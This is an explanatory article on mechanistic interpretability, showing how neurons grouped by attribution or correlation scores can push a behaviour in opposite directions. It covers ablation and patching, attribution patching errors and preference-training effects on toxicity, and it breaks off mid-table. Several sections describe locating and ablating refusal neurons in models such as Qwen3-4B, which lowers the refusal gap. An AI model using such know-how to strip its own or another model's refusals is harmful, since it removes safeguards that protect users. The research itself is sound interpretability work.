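# Model components that attribution methods group together but that have opposing causal effects

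## How components are selected and how their effects are measured

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, researchers score the parts, keep those with the highest scores, and intervene on them to see how the output changes. The selected parts may have opposing effects: of fifty neurons selected for some behaviour of a language model, thirty may push the model towards the behaviour and twenty away from it. Researchers often treat such a set as a single thing ("the refusal neurons", "the hallucination neurons") and switch it off or amplify it as a whole. Whether the selected parts all push in the same direction depends on how the researcher scored them, what the intervention replaced them with, and which metric was used to measure the behaviour.

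### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a vector of some thousands of numbers that runs through every layer of the network. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an output and adds it to the vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state after layer i as a running sum:

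r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + attention output⁽ⁱ⁾ + feed-forward output⁽ⁱ⁾

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An attention block contains several attention heads side by side. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. A feed-forward block, or MLP, contains thousands of neurons. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The key weight determines how strongly the current state activates the neuron. The value weight is the neuron's write direction, the vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

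Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate model that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Each entry, called an SAE latent, has its own activation and write direction. Heads, neurons, latents and the connections between them all count as components because a researcher can intervene on each one separately. Components' contributions add together, so one component can raise a logit that another lowers in the same run.

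### The behaviour metric and the signed effect

Determining whether a component promotes a behaviour requires a numerical measure of that behaviour. Arora and colleagues study subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Their metric m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a true and a wrong answer. This is also a logit difference, because the two probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

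The signed effect of component i is

e_i = m(intact) − m(without i).

Suppose that m is 3.0 in the intact model. If removing a neuron lowers m to 2.4, the neuron's signed effect is +0.6 and it promotes the behaviour. If removing another neuron raises m to 3.5, that neuron's effect is −0.5 and it opposes the behaviour. Papers differ in the order of subtraction. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, subtracts the altered value from the intact one, as here. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do the reverse, so a negative number in their formulas marks a component that promotes the behaviour. The sign flips again if the metric is a loss, where lower is better.

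Components have opposing effects only with respect to a particular metric. Swapping the two answers in a logit difference reverses the sign of every component's effect. For a less trivial example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all personal names. Its measured effect is positive if the metric is the correct name's logit, but zero if the metric is the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's.

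A badly chosen metric can also hide opposition. Zhang and Nanda tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences that call for one of two names. They ran the model on an altered sentence and restored each head's original activation in turn. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered runs, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Measured by probability, a head that earlier work had shown to hurt performance scored −0.022, too close to the average head to stand out. It did stand out when measured by logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

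Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, likewise trust the logit difference most. Components add to the residual stream, so they add roughly fixed amounts to the logit difference. Their effects on probability vary more, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. One weakness they note is that when a run favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model brings the two logits closer together, which looks like an improvement.

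### What each intervention measures

The words "without i" leave open what should stand in the component's place. Researchers have several answers, and each tests something different.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to zero | Does the behaviour depend on the component's whole contribution? |
| Mean ablation | Sets the activation to its average over many inputs | Does the behaviour depend on how the activation varies between inputs? |
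| Patching into the original run ("noising") | Copies in the activation from a contrasting input | Is the component's information about this input necessary? |
| Patching into the contrasting run ("denoising") | Copies in the activation from the original input | Is that information sufficient to bring the behaviour back? |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | Can a push in this direction produce or strengthen the behaviour? |

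*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary replacement value, since it is not inherently a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Whether a component is zeroed or patched can determine its measured effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 percent, but patching in their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 and a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on this nearly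 constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular city. It is therefore correct to describe the neurons as promoting the right answer under zero ablation and as nearly inert under patching.

The choice of replacement value matters more when components have opposing effects. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares replacing components' values with zeros, means, or values from other inputs. When the researchers replaced only the components they had found for a prediction, the results of the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the model kept its prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means, and 3 percent with values from other inputs. Zeros looked best because they also removed the effects of components that worked against the prediction.

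Noising and denoising can also identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that needs input from both A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does not restore it. If C needs just one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it. In a denoising experiment, patching a promoting component raises m above its value in the contrasting run.

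The choice of contrasting input can give a component's measured effect the wrong sign. When Zhang and Nanda created this input by adding random noise to the model's input vectors, a head that helps GPT-2 small notice repeated names appeared harmful. The harmful effect was absent when they used an ordinary sentence instead. They suspect that the noise had disrupted the head's normal function. This possibility is a reason to distrust negative effects that appear under only one kind of corruption.

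Of the ways to intervene on components, steering is the least like removing them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports attempts to replace one answer with another by suppressing some features and amplifying others. Usually the old answer disappeared but the new one did not appear. Interventions on random features suppressed the old answer about as often as interventions on the chosen features, but almost never produced the new one. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence that a set of components encodes the behaviour.

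### Selection by correlation

Testing every component by intervention takes a lot of compute, so much of the literature begins with a score that takes less. Correlational selection needs no intervention. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) records each neuron's activation at the last token of prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that show its opposite. It averages the activations over each set and keeps the 0.1 percent of neurons whose two averages differ most. Another correlational method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations, and rank components by how well it predicts or by the weights it assigns to them.

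*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) computes both a correlational and a causal score for the same neurons. The correlational score, information gain, measures how much knowing which of eight bins a neuron's activation falls into reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt. The causal score is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer after ablation. Only the causal score takes the model's output into account, so the two scores can rank the neurons differently. Information gain also has no sign, so it can be equally high for a neuron that becomes more active with the behaviour and for one that becomes less active.

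*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that it uses. It cites earlier probing studies that found linguistic properties in the activations of models whose task did not require them. A high correlational score shows that a network represents the information, but not whether the network uses it.

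### Selection by attribution

An attribution score estimates what an intervention would do, without performing it. The most common version, attribution patching, rests on a first-order approximation:

e_i ≈ (a_target − a_source) × ∂m/∂a

Here a_target is the component's activation on the prompt under study, and a_source is the activation that a patch would put in its place. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation rises. The score is the amount of activation the patch would remove, multiplied by this gradient. For zero ablation, a_source is 0, so the score is the activation times the gradient.

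The sign of a neuron's estimated effect can depend on the source prompt. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.4. If its activation on the source prompt is 0.5, the estimate is (2 − 0.5) × −0.4 = −0.6, and the neuron appears to oppose the behaviour. If its activation on the source prompt is 3, the estimate is (2 − 3) × −0.4 = +0.4, and the same neuron appears to promote the behaviour.

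Attribution patching is attractive because it takes far less computation than exact patching. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching needs a run of the model for each activation, while attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

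Attribution patching is inaccurate where the network's true response curves, because its formula assumes a straight line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the component. Across fourteen pairings of model and task, the average error on the five strongest components was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. When the curvature term is as large as the estimate, even the estimate's sign may be wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) adds that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to be in the same direction. This shared error could flip the estimated signs of many weak components at once.

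Attribution patching sometimes gets the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares its estimates with the effects measured by exact patching in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates and measured effects had a correlation of 0.95. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for directional perturbations, but exact patching measured a negative effect.

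Attribution is still the better guide to whether a neuron matters. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), attribution methods identified dispensable neurons two to four orders of magnitude more accurately than rankings by activation or weight size. Attribution is less reliable about the direction of an effect, and researchers often discard the direction on purpose. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* ranks neurons and heads by the absolute value of the attribution score. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts do not cancel. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a component, but because the score is unsigned, a component that strongly opposes the behaviour ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.

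### Three different faults

When a selected set of components doesn't have the effect its label describes, the components may have no effect, they may have the reverse of the expected effect, or some may have positive effects and others negative ones.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives examples of the first two. It applied one selection method to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B and found neurons with a causal effect for only two, safety and sycophancy. For the other six, the method selected neurons that responded to the perturbation but did not cause the behaviour. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, ablating the neurons selected for writing code made the model produce more code, although their label implies it would produce less.

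A mixed-sign group contains some components that promote a behaviour and others that oppose it. If the two sides are about equally strong, ablating the whole group has little effect, and the components look inert. If the opposing side is stronger, ablating the group increases the behaviour, and the whole group looks reversed even though much of it promotes the behaviour. Distinguishing a mixed-sign group from an inert or reversed one requires measuring the signed effects of individual components or subsets.

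Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, deliberately looked for both neurons that support correct answers and neurons that inhibit them. They scored neurons by their estimated contribution to the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then labeled the top of the signed ranking "good" and the bottom "bad". They write that earlier methods focus only on supportive neurons. That fits methods that keep the top of a signed ranking, but methods that rank by absolute value also select inhibitory neurons and give them the same label. To improve performance, Li and colleagues doubled the activations of the good neurons and set those of the bad neurons to zero.

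## Why neurons that respond alike can push in opposite directions

A feed-forward neuron affects the output by adding its write direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Let d be the direction in the residual stream along which a behaviour metric rises. The neuron's direct contribution to the metric is then

contribution of neuron i = a_i × (w_i · d)

where a_i is the activation and w_i is the write direction. The dot product w_i · d, the neuron's coupling to the behaviour, measures how far the write direction points along d. The weights fix the coupling, while the activation changes with every prompt.

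Either factor can be negative. A negative coupling means the write direction points away from the behaviour. Negative activations are less familiar, because older networks often used an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. Current models use smoother functions that let small negative values through, and most also multiply the result by a second weighted sum of the inputs, which can have either sign. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that about half of all feed-forward neurons had negative average activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The share was 87 percent in the older GPT-2 Medium. When both factors are negative, the neuron pushes towards the behaviour.

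### Four neurons with the same score

Many correlational methods rank neurons by how much their activation changes between prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that do not. For example, four neurons might have couplings of +0.5 or −0.5 and activation changes of +2 or −2.

| Neuron | Coupling | Change in activation | Contribution to the change in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
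| B | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 | +2 | −1 |
| D | −0.5 | −2 | +1 |

All four neurons tie when ranked by absolute activation change. A and D each raise the metric by 1, and B and C each lower it by 1. If a researcher patches all four back to their values on the other prompts, the metric does not change, and the group's net-to-gross ratio is 0.

The product of activation change and coupling separates the neurons, but only if the researcher keeps its sign, since its absolute value is 1 for all four. The signed activation change alone is not enough, because A and C both become more active with the behaviour but make opposite contributions. Ranking by coupling alone fails in the same way for A and B.

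The result also depends on whether the researcher patches a neuron or sets it to zero, because only zero ablation removes the whole activation. Suppose neuron D lowers the metric by 0.5 per unit of activation, and its activation is 3 on ordinary prompts and 1 on prompts that show the behaviour. The fall of 2 raises the metric by 1, so D promotes the behaviour under patching. But D still contributes −0.5 on the prompts that show the behaviour, so setting it to zero raises the metric by 0.5, and D opposes the behaviour under zero ablation. If its activation had fallen from 1 to −1, D would have promoted the behaviour under both interventions.

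### Perturbation probing

*Perturbation Probing* uses the product of coupling and activation change as its score. Its main case is the refusal of harmful requests in Qwen3-4B, a model with 350,208 feed-forward neurons. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers define the metric, a logit gap F. It is the average logit of words that typically open a refusal ("I", "Sorry") minus the average logit of words that typically open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). A positive gap predicts a refusal. The prediction matched the model's actual response on 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts in three model families.
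2. They compute the direction d from the weights. The model obtains each token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token. The average vector of the refusal words minus the average vector of the compliance words is therefore the direction along which F rises.
3. They compute each neuron's coupling, c_n, as the dot product of d with the neuron's write direction.
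4. They run each prompt twice, once as written and once with a small alteration, which for refusal is a misspelling of the key words. The response Δa_n is the neuron's activation on the altered prompt minus its activation on the original.
5. They multiply the two numbers to get the signed importance, I_n = c_n × Δa_n. The sum of I_n over all neurons approximates the change in F.

The formula closely resembles attribution patching, with the coupling in place of the gradient. But the coupling covers only the direct path from the neuron to the logits, while a gradient also includes what later layers do with the neuron's output. In Gemma models, which normalize the output of each block, the simple coupling gave false positives in early layers. To fix this, the researchers nudged each neuron's activation up and down and measured how F changed.

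They also tried ranking neurons by |Δa_n| alone. Ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10. They explain that some of the additional neurons had contributions of the opposite sign, which partly cancelled the effect. Adding inert neurons would have left the total unchanged, so if the effects are additive, the forty extra neurons must on balance have opposed the first ten. This is an inference, because the paper does not list the forty neurons' individual effects.

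The selection rule does not guarantee that the selected neurons push in a consistent direction, although the paper says the signed product solves this problem. The final ranking uses the absolute value |I_n|, and the algorithm combines prompts by taking the root mean square of the products, which also discards the sign. All four neurons in the example above would score 1. Multiplying by the coupling removes neurons that respond strongly but barely write along d, but not neurons that write strongly in the wrong direction.

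In Qwen3-4B, however, the paper's twenty top-ranked neurons all have negative signed products, from −2.06 to −0.32. A negative product means that misspelling the key words lowered the refusal gap through that neuron. Each neuron's response to the correctly spelled words in the original prompt therefore favoured refusal.

Other models give less reassuring results. The researchers compared their ranking with gradient-based ones by ablating the top 10 and then the top 50 neurons from each. One of these, integrated gradients, multiplies a neuron's activation by the average gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. In six cases the sign of the effect changed between the two group sizes:

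| Model | Ranking | Change in refusal gap, top 10 ablated | Change in refusal gap, top 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Gradient | +31.6% | −31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Gradient × activation | +13.4% | −29.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Perturbation probing | +4.5% | −29.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gradient × activation | +15.1% | −40.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Integrated gradients | +4.5% | −49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perturbation probing | +3.6% | −33.7% |

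Ablating the top ten neurons raised the gap, so on balance they opposed refusal. Ablating all fifty lowered it, so the other forty on balance promoted refusal. Unless interactions between neurons explain the reversal, each of these groups of fifty is a mixed-sign group. The rises under perturbation probing and integrated gradients are small and may be noise, but the 31.6 percent rise under the plain gradient is less likely to be. According to the paper, perturbation probing avoids the gradient methods' failure on the 2B model because it separates neurons with opposite effects. But ablating the top ten neurons it selected on that model also moved the gap the wrong way, though by much less than with the plain gradient.

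Even in Qwen3-4B, signed importance poorly predicts the effect of ablating the top-ranked neurons. On 200 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, ablating the top ten neurons lowered the gap by 1.8 percent, while ablating the top twenty lowered it by 39.7 percent. The first ten should have had a larger effect than the next ten, since their absolute products add up to 10.0, compared with 3.9. In the paper's comparison with gradient methods, ablating ten neurons in the same model lowered the gap by 56.2 percent, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

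Part of the problem may be that Δa_n measures a change between two prompts, while ablation removes the whole activation. The matching product for zero ablation is c_n × a_n, the coupling times the activation on the original prompt. This predicted an average change along d of −38.5 from ablating the top fifty neurons, close to the measured −37.9. The prediction was less accurate in Llama-3.2-3B, where the measured effect was 11 percent larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37 percent larger for 1,000.

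### Opposite write directions can have the same effect

*Perturbation Probing* divides its fifty refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B into 22 "gatekeepers", which have positive couplings, and 28 "amplifiers", which have negative ones. The paper describes both kinds as supporting refusal, even though an amplifier's write direction favours compliance words over refusal words. In its account, gatekeepers promote refusal directly and amplifiers suppress compliance.

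This is possible because the effect also depends on the activation. An amplifier supports refusal if its activation is lower on the original harmful prompt than on the misspelled version, because the harmful words then reduce a push towards compliance. In the four-neuron example, gatekeepers correspond to neuron A and amplifiers to neuron D. The paper's top twenty neurons fit this account. Six are labelled gatekeepers and fourteen amplifiers, and all twenty have products of the same sign. For one amplifier in layer 35, the paper gives a response of 12.3 and a product of −0.514, which implies a coupling of about −0.04. Misspelling the key words raised this neuron's activation.

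Zero ablation gives less clear evidence that the amplifiers promote refusal. If an amplifier's activation on the original prompt is negative, setting it to zero removes a push towards refusal. If the activation is still positive, setting it to zero removes a push towards compliance, and the refusal gap rises. The researchers report that ablating both kinds together lowered the gap by within 12.6 percent of the sum of the two separate effects, so the effects roughly add up. This does not show that they have the same sign, because a strong positive effect and a weaker negative one can also add up. The paper does not give the separate effect of each kind, which would answer the question.

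The metric also limits what "promoting refusal" means here, because the gap concerns only the first word of the response. Ablating the fifty neurons changed the form of the response on 80 percent of 520 harmful prompts, mostly from a standard refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. On 7 of 17 prompts about suicide, ablation made the refusal firmer, which the researchers explain by saying that some of the fifty neurons soften the phrasing of refusals. The ranking of neurons also depends on the words used to define the gap. With an entirely different refusal word, the top fifty neurons overlapped with the original fifty by only 30 percent.

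### Whether contributions add up

When we add up the contributions of individual neurons, we assume that removing one does not change what the others contribute. Within a layer, this holds for activations, because all the neurons read the same input. But ablating a neuron alters the residual stream that later layers read, so the activations of neurons in those layers can change.

*Perturbation Probing* tests the assumption on pairs of neurons. The violation for neurons i and j is

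ε_ij = |ΔF_ij − ΔF_i − ΔF_j| / |ΔF_ij|

where ΔF_i and ΔF_j are the changes in the gap after ablating each neuron alone, and ΔF_ij is the change after ablating both. The researchers took the top fifteen neurons in each of four models, which gives 105 pairs per model. In Qwen3-4B, the mean violation was 0.022, so the joint effect differed from the sum by about 2 percent. This average covers only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect larger than 0.5 on the gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean violation was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test gave no useful answer.

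The measure also works badly for neurons that oppose each other, because it divides by the joint effect. Suppose that two neurons have effects of 0.6 and 0.5, and their joint effect is 1.05 instead of the sum, 1.1. The violation is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.05. If the effects are 0.6 and −0.5 and the joint effect is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the absolute error is the same, but the violation is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. A low average violation is therefore easiest to get in a group whose members all push the same way.

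Pairs can also appear to interact strongly because the researcher counts changed answers instead of measuring logits. In Qwen3.5-2B, the same paper found that ablating one neuron changed the model's answer on one prompt, ablating another changed it on two, and ablating both changed it on five. The researchers call this a cooperative effect. But an answer changes only when the logit gap crosses zero, so two additive shifts can together change answers that neither changes alone.

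Yavuz provides a more thorough check, because a pair test cannot detect interactions among many neurons. For each selected group of twelve neurons, Yavuz measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets. For the questions about capital cities, the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99 percent of the variation between subsets. A second set of questions required two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands. For these, Yavuz patched in activations from a question about the first step alone. The sums explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation in three models, and subsets had on average about four-fifths of the effect that the sums predicted. Strong interactions between pairs were rare, at most 11 in 660.

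Adding up the effects of individual neurons is thus a reasonable first approximation for small groups, though it tends to overstate the total in the harder task. However, Yavuz chose the neurons for the two-step questions because patching them reduced the model's preference for the correct answer the most. These groups therefore consisted largely of neurons that push the same way, and the results may not carry over to groups that include neurons with strong opposing effects.

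### How preference training lowers toxicity

Older research on toxic language shows neurons pushing in opposite directions across a whole network. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to train a model to favour one kind of output over another. In 2024, Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity after DPO to reduced activations in a few "toxic neurons", whose write directions point towards toxic words.

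Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in four models. They trained a probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text and used its weights as the toxicity direction. They then patched the 256 neurons whose write directions were closest to it, replacing their activations with their post-DPO averages. This produced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved.

To find the rest, they calculated how each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction changed during training. They took the neurons whose contribution had decreased and sorted them into four groups by the direction each neuron writes in and the sign of its activation before training. The last two columns of the table show each group's share of these neurons.

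| Write direction | Activation before DPO | Push before DPO | Change in activation | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Towards toxicity | Down | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Away from toxicity | Down | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Away from toxicity | Up | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Towards toxicity | Up | 25.5% | 50.9% |

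The earlier explanation covers only the first row. The largest group in GPT-2 Medium is in the last row. Its neurons write away from toxicity, but their activations were negative, so they pushed towards it.

The activation changes in the table follow from how the researchers sorted the neurons. DPO barely altered the write directions, so if a neuron writes towards toxicity and its contribution fell, its activation must have fallen too. Patching provides independent evidence. When Yang and colleagues set all four groups of neurons to their post-DPO activations, the average toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs fell from 0.496 to 0.278, close to DPO's 0.241. In GPT-2 Medium, it fell from 0.545 to 0.139, well below DPO's 0.210.

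Patching probably outperformed DPO in GPT-2 Medium because it left out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity DPO had increased. Across the four models, DPO reduced this contribution in 52 to 58 percent of neurons and increased it in the rest. Patching only the neurons with increased contributions raised toxicity in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium. The drop in toxicity after DPO is therefore a small net result of changes in opposite directions.

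There is little reason to read the four groups as specialized parts of a toxicity mechanism. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and the alignment with the toxicity direction was at most 0.004. The groups were nearly equal in size in Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect if the two signs were unrelated. When the single toxicity direction in GPT-2 Medium was replaced with three, for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7 percent of neurons wrote towards at least one and away from at least one other. This is about what chance would produce, since three coin tosses give a mixed result 75 percent of the time. For most neurons, the label "toxic" or "anti-toxic" therefore depends on which direction the researcher chooses.

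Yang and colleagues could still use the two signs to reduce toxicity without any training. They changed activations by 1 percent, strengthening or weakening each neuron according to its write direction and the sign of its activation. Doing this to 55 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered toxicity to 0.241, the same score as DPO. Multiplying all these activations by the same factor would have scaled the pushes towards and away from toxicity alike.

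Later work suggests that the diffuse pattern comes from DPO rather than from toxicity itself. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained models so that a second network could no longer distinguish the internal states of toxic continuations from those of harmless ones. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the toxicity score on toxic examples to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. They conclude that their method, unlike the others they tested, makes deep changes concentrated in neurons that encode toxicity. The number of neurons of each sign that contribute to a reduction in toxicity may therefore depend on the training method.

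### Selection by activation difference

Contrastive neuron attribution, the method of *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, scores neurons by only one of the two factors, the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations on two opposite sets of prompts. The score does not include the write direction or a gradient, so neurons A, B, C and D from the example would all be grouped together. A filter removes neurons that are active whatever the topic, defined as those among the most active 0.1 percent on at least 80 percent of varied prompts, but it does not separate the remaining neurons by the direction in which they push.

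The researchers then multiply the activation of every selected neuron by the same number. When they ablated groups selected for refusal, refusal rates fell in all eight instruction-tuned models, so on balance these groups promoted refusal. They do not report the effects of individual neurons, so the share that opposed refusal could be anywhere from zero to a large minority.

The same rule also selects neurons in models that hardly show the behaviour. In the base models, before instruction training, it selected neurons with comparable activation differences. Changing their activations altered the content of the responses but did not make the models refuse.

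*Model Neuroscience*, by Nous Research, which developed the method, notes that amplifying a selected group degrades the quality of the text while ablating it does not, and leaves the reason open. Mixed signs alone cannot explain this difference, because if the neurons' contributions simply add up, doubling their activations changes the metric by exactly as much as setting them to zero, in the opposite direction, whatever their signs. The explanation must involve a part of the network that does not respond in proportion to its input, such as a later layer that receives unusually large inputs.

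*Faithfulness to Refusal* compares rules for choosing which parts of a network to zero, and shows that a score based on size can move a behaviour the wrong way. It tried to increase refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing weight-matrix rows that favour compliance, where each row computes one number in a layer's output. Selecting rows by a signed attribution score raised the refusal rate on prompts involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 percent. Selecting them by average absolute activation instead lowered the refusal rate on hate prompts from 49 to 12 percent.

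They explain that the rows with large activations included some that support refusal. But at most 0.01 percent of the rows selected by activation size scored strongly for refusal or compliance specifically, compared with 1.9 to 8.5 percent of those selected by the attribution methods. So the result is better evidence that activation size poorly predicts the direction of a row's effect than that the selected rows were evenly split between refusal and compliance.

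Researchers can check the write directions after selecting neurons by another method. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies how a model chooses between two documents and identifies a direction in layer 13 that tracks the choice. It multiplies each selected neuron's activation by that neuron's coupling to the direction and adds up the results. If one answer based on each document is picked at random from the 592 test cases, the answer based on the second document has the higher sum 93 percent of the time. Randomly selected neurons from the same layers averaged 54 percent, close to chance. This shows that the group as a whole writes information about the choice. Since the test uses only the sum, it would also succeed if a minority of the neurons wrote in the opposite direction.

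Li and colleagues use the sign of each neuron's estimated effect when selecting neurons. They score each neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the correct option. They add the scores from three versions of each question, with the answer options in different orders, so that a neuron that merely favours option A does not appear to support the correct answer. They also discard any neuron that ranks among the most supportive on one question and among the most inhibitory on another, so the remaining neurons have a consistent estimated sign on the five questions used for selection.

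## Why correlation with a behaviour does not fix the direction of an effect

Activation differences alone cannot distinguish neurons that have opposite effects on a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that any statistic based only on a model's activations and outputs on natural prompts can leave both the size and the sign of an intervention's effect undetermined. This includes more refined statistics, such as a regression or a test that allows for correlated features.

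### Two features that always rise together

The paper's simplest example has an activation with two coordinates that are always equal. The activation is H = (X, X), where X varies between prompts, and the output is the second coordinate, x₂. A researcher fits a linear regression probe that predicts the output from the first coordinate, x₁. Since x₁ equals the output on every prompt, the slope is exactly 1, and the probe predicts that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output depends only on x₂, which the intervention does not change.

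If the output is instead 2x₂ − x₁, the probe's sign is wrong. On natural prompts the output is still 2X − X = X, so the data are the same and the slope is still 1. But adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the output to 2X − (X + 1) = X − 1, a fall of 1 where the probe predicts a rise of 1.

The two coordinates now form a mixed-sign group. When X = 1, the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 raises the output to 2, so x₁ has a signed effect of −1. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output to −1, so x₂ has a signed effect of +2. Both coordinates correlate perfectly with the output, so selecting by correlation would pick both. The group's net-to-gross ratio is 1/3.

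More generally, because x₁ and x₂ both equal X on every natural prompt, the output a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ also equals X, whatever the value of a. Adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the output by a. Natural prompts therefore give no evidence about whether this effect is 1, 0 or −1.

### The general result

Let H be the model's activations, F(H) the output, and Δ the edit that an intervention makes to the activations. The first-order effect of the intervention, averaged over prompts, is

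α = E[Δ · ∇F(H)]

Δ is the same vector on every prompt for steering, but for zero ablation it is the negative of the component's contribution on that prompt. Guo and colleagues subtract the output before the edit from the output after it, so for ablation α has the opposite sign to the signed effect used here.

Let V be the set of directions in which natural activations differ from one another. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to all of V, and define a second response function

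F′(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₀)

where h₀ is one of the natural activations. For every natural activation h, the difference h − h₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions have identical outputs. Every correlation, difference of means and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both. The effect of the edit, however, is α under F and α + ū · ζ under F′, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, some choice of ζ makes this sum equal to any number, positive or negative. In the two-coordinate example, V is the line on which x₁ = x₂, and ζ = (−1, 1) turns the output x₂ into 2x₂ − x₁.

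Edits usually move activations outside their natural range. Guo and colleagues compared prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, which gave groups of at most eleven. The differences among eleven points span at most ten dimensions, whereas the activations at a single token have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions in the models they studied. For the median latent, more than 99.9 percent of the steering edit lay outside V.

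The small groups account for part of that figure. With enough varied prompts, natural activations could differ in every direction, and the theorem would then place no limit on what researchers can learn from them. The theorem also assumes that the response could be almost any smooth function, whereas a trained model is one particular function. A researcher with the weights can compute that function's gradient instead of inferring the effect from correlations.

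### Three reasons why a probe's prediction can be wrong

Even when natural activations cover every direction, a linear probe can mispredict an intervention. Let ρ be the change that the probe predicts, which is its coefficient multiplied by the average change in its input. Guo and colleagues show that the error splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

| Term | Source of the error | Example | Probe's prediction, ρ | First-order effect, α |
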